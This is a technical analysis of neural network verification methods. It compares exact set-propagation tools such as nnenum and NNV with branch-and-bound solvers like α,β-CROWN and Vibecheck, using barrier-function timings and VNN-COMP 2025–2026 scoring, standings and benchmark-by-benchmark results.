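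### Exact checks of barrier functions

Neural barrier functions are another case with few inputs. The exact method of Zhang and colleagues visits only the regions that touch the boundary of the safe set. They timed it against an earlier exact method and two general-purpose SMT solvers, dReal and Z3:

| System | Inputs | Hidden layers | Boundary regions | New method | Earlier exact method | dReal and Z3 |
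|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux, a standard test system | 2 | 2 of 512 | 15 | 3.3 s | 631 s | over 3 hours |
| Drone avoiding a tree | 3 | 1 of 128 | 5,778 | 20.6 s | 207 s | over 3 hours |
| Eight-variable test system | 8 | 4 of 16 | 3,984 | 22.4 s | over 3 hours | over 3 hours |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 4 of 8 | 4,918 | 60.1 s | 299 s | not applicable |

The number of boundary regions predicts the running time much better than the number of neurons does. The first network has 1,024 hidden neurons but only 15 boundary regions, and it took the least time. The last has 32 neurons and took the most.

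These networks had also been trained to have few boundary regions. For a spacecraft network with two layers of 16 neurons, training with a weak penalty left 204,175 boundary regions, while a strong penalty left 13,930. Without the penalty, there were so many that verification timed out. Part of the success therefore comes from choosing a network that suits the method, which is possible when designing a new controller but not when checking an existing one.

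The poor results of dReal and Z3 are weak evidence about constraint solving in general, because neither program is designed for neural networks. The specialised solvers in the ACAS Xu comparisons couldn't simply replace them, because a barrier condition also involves the non-linear equations of the system that the network protects.

### What has changed since

None of the studies above timed exact enumeration against a GPU verifier like α,β-CROWN or against NeuralSAT, both of which came after the 2020 tests. These newer solvers compute tighter bounds and process many more subproblems at once, so the times for Marabou and Neurify are a poor guide to how fast current solvers are.

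nnenum has changed as well. It now prunes, which should help most on property 1, its weakest in 2020.

*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) describes a C++ implementation of exact enumeration without pruning that handles leaky ReLU, hard tanh, hard sigmoid and the unit step as well as ReLU. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, so the tool splits a set as it does for ReLU and then shrinks one coordinate of the negative half. Hard tanh is flat at both ends and sloped in the middle, so a single neuron can split a set into three, and the number of sets can grow even faster than with ReLUs.

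## What the verification competitions show

The best evidence on how set propagation compares with modern GPU solvers comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. The general chairs in 2026, Taylor Johnson and Stanley Bak, belong to the teams behind the star-set tools NNV and nnenum, so the competition is not run by people who favour constraint solving. NNV and nnenum still finished far behind the best branch-and-bound solvers, even on several benchmarks where few inputs vary.

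### Rules and scoring

A benchmark is a group of related instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit. Researchers and companies propose the benchmarks, and the teams that enter tools vote on them. Since 2024, benchmarks with votes from at least half the teams have gone into the regular track, and the rest into an extended track. Ladner and colleagues list 24 regular benchmarks for 2026, with 3,373 instances, and six extended ones.

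The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each team chooses between a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and machines with fewer processors and a GPU.

A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. The organisers then score each tool on a benchmark as a percentage of the highest total any tool reached there, counting negative totals as zero. Each benchmark is therefore worth at most 100 points, and the maximum score in the 2026 regular track was 2,400.

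This gives every benchmark the same weight, however many instances it has. Cersyve has 12 instances and safeNLP has 1,080, so one correct answer adds 8.3 to the final score on Cersyve and 0.09 on safeNLP. One wrong answer on Cersyve cancels 15 correct ones, which is more than its 12 instances can provide.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organisers dropped the speed bonus that year, so a proof found after one second now scores the same as one found just before the time limit. A tool that computes the complete output set, or every unsafe input, also gets the same 10 points as one that returns only a verdict.

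### The standings in 2025 and 2026

The regular track in 2026 ended as follows. A penalty is an answer that cost 150 points.

| Tool | Place in 2025, of 7 | Place in 2026, of 13 | Score in 2026 | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | new | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
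| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | new | 7 | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | new | 8 | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | new | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | new | 10 | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 12 | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
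| Agate | new | 13 | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

nnenum fell from sixth place to eleventh only because five new tools finished ahead of it. Among the seven tools that competed in both years, it was sixth both times. NNV overtook CORA but stayed fifth because Vibecheck came in above it. In 2025, NNV and nnenum would have swapped places under an alternative scoring scheme that Kaulen and colleagues considered. In 2026, NNV scored more than twice as much as nnenum.

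nnenum's total is low partly because it has results on only 12 of the 24 benchmarks, and the others count as zero. But on those 12 alone, nnenum scored 489, while NNV scored about 860 and α,β-CROWN reached the maximum of 1,200. Penalties don't explain the gap either. If nnenum's 58 penalised answers had earned zero instead of losing points, its total would have been about 617, which would still have put it eleventh.

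The effect of hardware is harder to separate out. nnenum ran on the machine without a GPU, while ten of the other twelve tools used a GPU. SuperSimple, a basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen entered as a baseline, gives a rough comparison because it also ran without a GPU. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and stops if these don't prove the property. It scored 176 points more than nnenum even though it never splits anything.

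SuperSimple's lead comes from counterexamples, which it finds with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that changes an input in small steps, each chosen to bring the output closer to a violation. On the CORA benchmark, a set of image classifiers proposed by the developers of the tool of that name, nnenum and SuperSimple each proved 21 properties. SuperSimple also found 126 violations, while nnenum found one, so SuperSimple scored 96.7 and nnenum 14.5. Any verifier can run such an attack before it starts on a proof, so this difference is weak evidence about star sets. The number of proofs is a better measure of the two routes, and nnenum ranked ninth on it, ahead of SuperSimple and n2v.

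Penalties did change the order higher up, where NeuralSAT would otherwise have passed PyRAT and finished third. Of its 94 penalties, 86 were on safeNLP, where 662 instances have a known violation. NeuralSAT found valid counterexamples for 573 of these, and adding the 86 penalties gives 659, almost the full number. This suggests that NeuralSAT correctly classified most of the penalised instances as unsafe but produced counterexamples that failed the organisers' check. The same may be true of nnenum's 54 penalties on safeNLP. Agate's developer, David Shriver, attributes his tool's poor result to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

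The choice of benchmarks could also favour one tool. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, some with collaborators, and for several image benchmarks it removed the instances that plain CROWN could prove. But these seven don't explain the tool's lead, because it scored 100 on all 17 benchmarks that others proposed and lost points only on those its own team proposed.

### Results by network shape

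The number of properties proved on each benchmark shows more clearly where set propagation keeps up. The input and parameter counts below come from Ladner and colleagues. Vibecheck proved the same number of properties as α,β-CROWN in every row.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | nnenum | NNV | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| Cersyve | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
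| LinearizeNN | 4 | 203,000 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 130 | 139 |
| cGAN | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| SAT ReLU | 2 to 100 | 100 to 35,000 | 3 | 0 | 50 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 4,000 | 262 | 254 | 418 |
| Collins RUL | 400 to 800 | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| CORA's image classifiers | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 21 | 0 | 25 |
| MetaRoom | 5,376 | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 50 | 92 | 93 |
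| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | no result | 80 | 139 |

Having few inputs does seem to help the star-set tools. On the six regular benchmarks where at most six inputs vary, nnenum averaged 40 points per benchmark, compared with 14 on the other 18. NNV averaged 61 on those six and 44 on the others. But α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each scored the full 600 points on the six, so a small input dimension didn't give the star-set tools a lead.

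ACAS Xu no longer separates the leading tools. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck solved each of the 186 instances within 116 seconds. nnenum solved 183, proving every property that holds and finding 44 of the 47 violations.

The published running times differ more than the scores. The first 45 instances in the list appear to be property 1 on the 45 networks. nnenum took about 490 seconds for them in total, and PyRAT took about 73. In 2020, before it could prune, nnenum took 4,695 seconds on the same property on a laptop. Some of the improvement must come from the larger machine. NNV has improved even more, from proving property 1 on none of the networks in 2020 to proving it on 44, each in under 100 seconds.

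Both tools now try enlarged sets first, so these results don't measure exact enumeration by itself or show which proofs needed the exact step.

LinearizeNN also has few inputs, and nnenum solved all 60 of its instances. The benchmark comes from a system that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. A generator network turns four numbers into an image, and a controller responds to it. Each property requires the controller to stay close to a simple linear formula over one part of the input space. Nine tools solved every instance. SuperSimple solved 15, so most instances need some splitting, though evidently not much.

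The Collins RUL networks use 400 to 800 sensor readings to estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Although set propagation generally needs few inputs, nnenum, NNV and five other tools solved all 62 instances. The benchmark's robustness properties allow only 2 to 16 of the readings to vary, so their effective input dimension is much closer to that of ACAS Xu than the table suggests.

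#### Few inputs, but few proofs

nnenum did badly on TLLVerifyBench, although only two inputs vary. The benchmark uses the two-level lattice networks that Ferlez and Shoukry studied. The largest of these networks switch between 64 affine functions, which gives 2,016 boundary lines and at most about 2 million regions. nnenum could enumerate that many regions in minutes on a network as small as those in ACAS Xu.

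The likely explanation is the networks' width. The largest TLLVerifyBench network has 67 million parameters, about 5,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, so pushing one set through it takes about 5,000 times as much arithmetic if the tool stores the weight matrices in full. Most of the entries in these matrices are zeros because James Ferlez, who proposed the benchmark, had to stack each network's separate computation paths into one ordinary fully connected network so that most tools could read it. A verifier that skipped the zeros would avoid most of this arithmetic.

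Splitting the input square avoids enumerating the regions. PyRAT, which uses input splitting on small problems, solved all 32 instances. Agate, using only interval arithmetic and input splitting, proved 6 of the 20 properties that hold, twice as many as nnenum. So the wide network with two inputs is difficult for the existing star-set tools, although enumeration would seem feasible from the region counts alone. The time limit was about ten minutes, and a longer one might have changed the result.

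The cGAN benchmark is similar. Its networks turn five numbers into a picture of a road and then estimate the distance to the car in it. Neither nnenum nor NNV proved any of its properties. Some of the networks are vision transformers, which contain functions other than ReLU, so star sets can't represent their outputs exactly. The others probably have too many neurons. With five inputs and 10,000 ReLUs, the rough estimate n^d/d! gives about 8 × 10^17 regions, some 40 million times the figure for ACAS Xu. The benchmark's small input boxes contain far fewer regions, but a low input dimension clearly helps less when the layers are this wide.

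On Cersyve, nnenum proved none of the six properties that hold, and NNV proved one. Width can't explain these results, because the networks have at most 4,000 parameters. Each network combines a controller, a model of the system it controls, and a safety certificate, which is a function meant to prove that the system stays safe. One difference from ACAS Xu is that the input set is the entire state space, so most boundaries between regions probably fall inside it. Another is the time limit of about 90 seconds.

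The cause may also be incomplete support for residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it back later. The Cersyve networks have these connections, and nnenum's team had only added "some support" for them in 2026. PyRAT and CORA, which both combine zonotopes with splitting and pruning, each proved five of the six properties, so sets in general are not the obstacle here.

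The results are even more puzzling on LSNC-ReLU, where the task is to prove that a small drone settles into a stable position. Ladner and colleagues list six inputs and only 275 parameters for this benchmark, yet NNV proved none of its 68 true properties and nnenum has no result. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68. If the parameter count is right, the number of regions seems unlikely to explain NNV's failure.

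#### Where pruning matters most

The SAT ReLU benchmark shows the advantage of pruning most clearly. Edoardo Manino built it from logical formulas with up to 100 true/false variables. Each network has one hidden layer and represents each variable as an input between 0 and 1. A second output is positive if any input is neither 0 nor 1, and a violation requires that output to be at most zero, so only inputs of exactly 0 or 1 can produce a violation.

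This design guarantees that a network with v inputs has at least 2^v regions. Suppose two corners of the input cube, such as (0, 0) and (0, 1), lay in the same region. The second output is at most zero at both corners and affine on the region, so it would also be at most zero at their midpoint, (0, 0.5). But 0.5 is neither 0 nor 1, so the output has to be positive there. Each corner therefore lies in its own region, which gives over a million regions for 20 inputs and about 10^30 for 100.

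Exact enumeration is impractical on the larger networks. nnenum proved 3 of the 50 safe instances and NNV proved none. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and Vibecheck all solved all 100 instances, with about 100 seconds for each instance. These solvers don't have to check every corner, because fixing a few inputs can be enough to show that a clause of the formula fails.

safeNLP falls between these cases. Its networks decide whether a sentence belongs to a certain class, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model first turns the sentence into 30 numbers, and the input set is a box around the numbers for many rephrasings of it. The network has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, for which the worst-case bound is about 2 × 10^29 regions.

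Without splitting, SuperSimple proved 161 of the 418 safeNLP properties that hold. nnenum and NNV proved about 100 more, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 418 within the 20-second limit. The star-set tools probably verified the boxes with few unstable neurons and ran out of time on the others, but the published results don't include counts of unstable neurons that could confirm this.

#### Image networks

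MetaRoom tests whether a classifier still recognises an object in a room after the camera moves or turns very slightly. The movement has a single dimension, which would suit set propagation well, but the benchmark gives each of the 5,376 pixel values its own independent range. A star set for the resulting box needs 5,376 generators.

NNV still proved 92 of the 93 MetaRoom properties, and n2v, its successor in Python, proved 91. The changes to each pixel are tiny, so few neurons should be unstable. However, nnenum proved only 50. All three tools use star sets, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps how they store convolutional layers or the methods that NNV and n2v can fall back on when star sets become too slow.

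### Answers that count as proofs

One of those fallback methods, conformal prediction, doesn't strictly prove that a property holds. NNV and n2v can use it to calculate, from the network's outputs on sample inputs, a range that should contain the next output with a chosen probability. NNV's developers say it scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. A tool that uses it can return "holds" even when some input in the set violates the property.

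The results don't show which of NNV's answers came from this method, but NNV likely used it on TinyImageNet. NNV reported that 80 properties held there and 93 held on CIFAR100, another set of large image classifiers. It finished ahead of PyRAT and Bright on CIFAR100, but proved no properties on CORA's much smaller image classifiers. The time limits differ (100 seconds for the large networks and 30 for the small ones), but it would be surprising if star sets could handle the large networks and fail on all the small ones. NNV's results on the two large benchmarks are therefore weak evidence for set propagation.

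SobolBox samples the network, pushes the most extreme outputs further by numerical optimisation, and returns "holds" if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The range can be narrower than the true one, so a violation may lie outside it. Even so, SobolBox scored 100 on both TLLVerifyBench and LinearizeNN, earned points for 115 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold, and received only two penalties, both on cGAN.

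The competition organisers usually don't know whether a property holds, so they treat "holds" as correct unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. A guess of "holds" that no tool refutes therefore earns as many points as a proof, and an unsound method loses points only if another tool's attack succeeds.

One result near the top of the table also depends on this rule. ACT reported that all 200 properties of a vision transformer benchmark hold, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Because scores depend on the best tool, ACT's 200 answers reduced α,β-CROWN's score on this benchmark from 100 to 61.5. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but the benchmark is a poor test of whether its answers are right. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had removed the instances where a strong attack succeeded, and warns that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. On another benchmark,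 ACT received seven penalties on the eight instances with known violations.

Two opposite answers can earn points on the same instance. The extended track included 50 instances about a cruise controller. α,β-CROWN received points for 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each received points for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, one more than the number of instances, the organisers must have accepted both a proof and a counterexample on at least one instance. This probably happened because they accept counterexamples that narrowly miss the output constraints.

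SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench are better tests of correctness because their answers are known. SuperSimple received all 14 of its penalties on SAT ReLU, and CORA received its only penalty there. α,β-CROWN's only penalty was on SoundnessBench. The organisers plan to use known answers to judge results in future competitions, and in the longer term they want solvers to produce proofs that another program can check.

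### Vibecheck

Vibecheck finished second in its first year. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, are also on nnenum's team. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that a language model wrote the program from their instructions. They spent two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, mostly with the model Opus 4.8.

Vibecheck, Bak's newer tool, still includes nnenum's star sets and zonotopes, but it leaves the splitting to branch and bound. This is significant because Bak helped make exact enumeration fast. The developers don't say how much each method contributes, so it isn't clear how often the star sets still matter.

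On the 12 benchmarks where nnenum has results, Vibecheck scored 1,193.5 out of 1,200, compared with 489.3 for nnenum. Two people worked on both tools, which helps the comparison, but the tools differ in more than their search. Vibecheck ran on a GPU and used Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, whereas nnenum normally uses a free one. Vibecheck also found 127 violations on CORA's image classifiers, where nnenum found one, so part of its lead comes from being better at finding counterexamples.

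nnenum is still faster on some of the easiest problems. On the 45 ACAS Xu instances that appear to be property 1, it took between 1 and 78 seconds, while Vibecheck took between 3.3 and 5.4 seconds. On the first instance, nnenum finished in 1 second and Vibecheck in 3.6. A verifier that relaxes, prunes and uses a GPU takes a little longer to get going, but its running time varies much less from one network to the next.

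Vibecheck received no penalties on the regular track's 3,373 instances and gave the right answer on all 100 SAT ReLU formulas. It also had the highest score on SoundnessBench, with 14 proofs and 39 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found six more counterexamples there but lost 150 points for its one wrong answer.

Vibecheck fell behind α,β-CROWN mainly on large or unusual image networks. For the image classifiers trained to be robust, Kaulen had deliberately included instances that α,β-CROWN couldn't finish in 1,000 seconds. On these classifiers, Vibecheck proved 22 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 27. On VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, Vibecheck proved 16 and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On traffic-sign recognition networks whose weights are only +1 or −1 in most layers, no tool proved any properties, but α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22.
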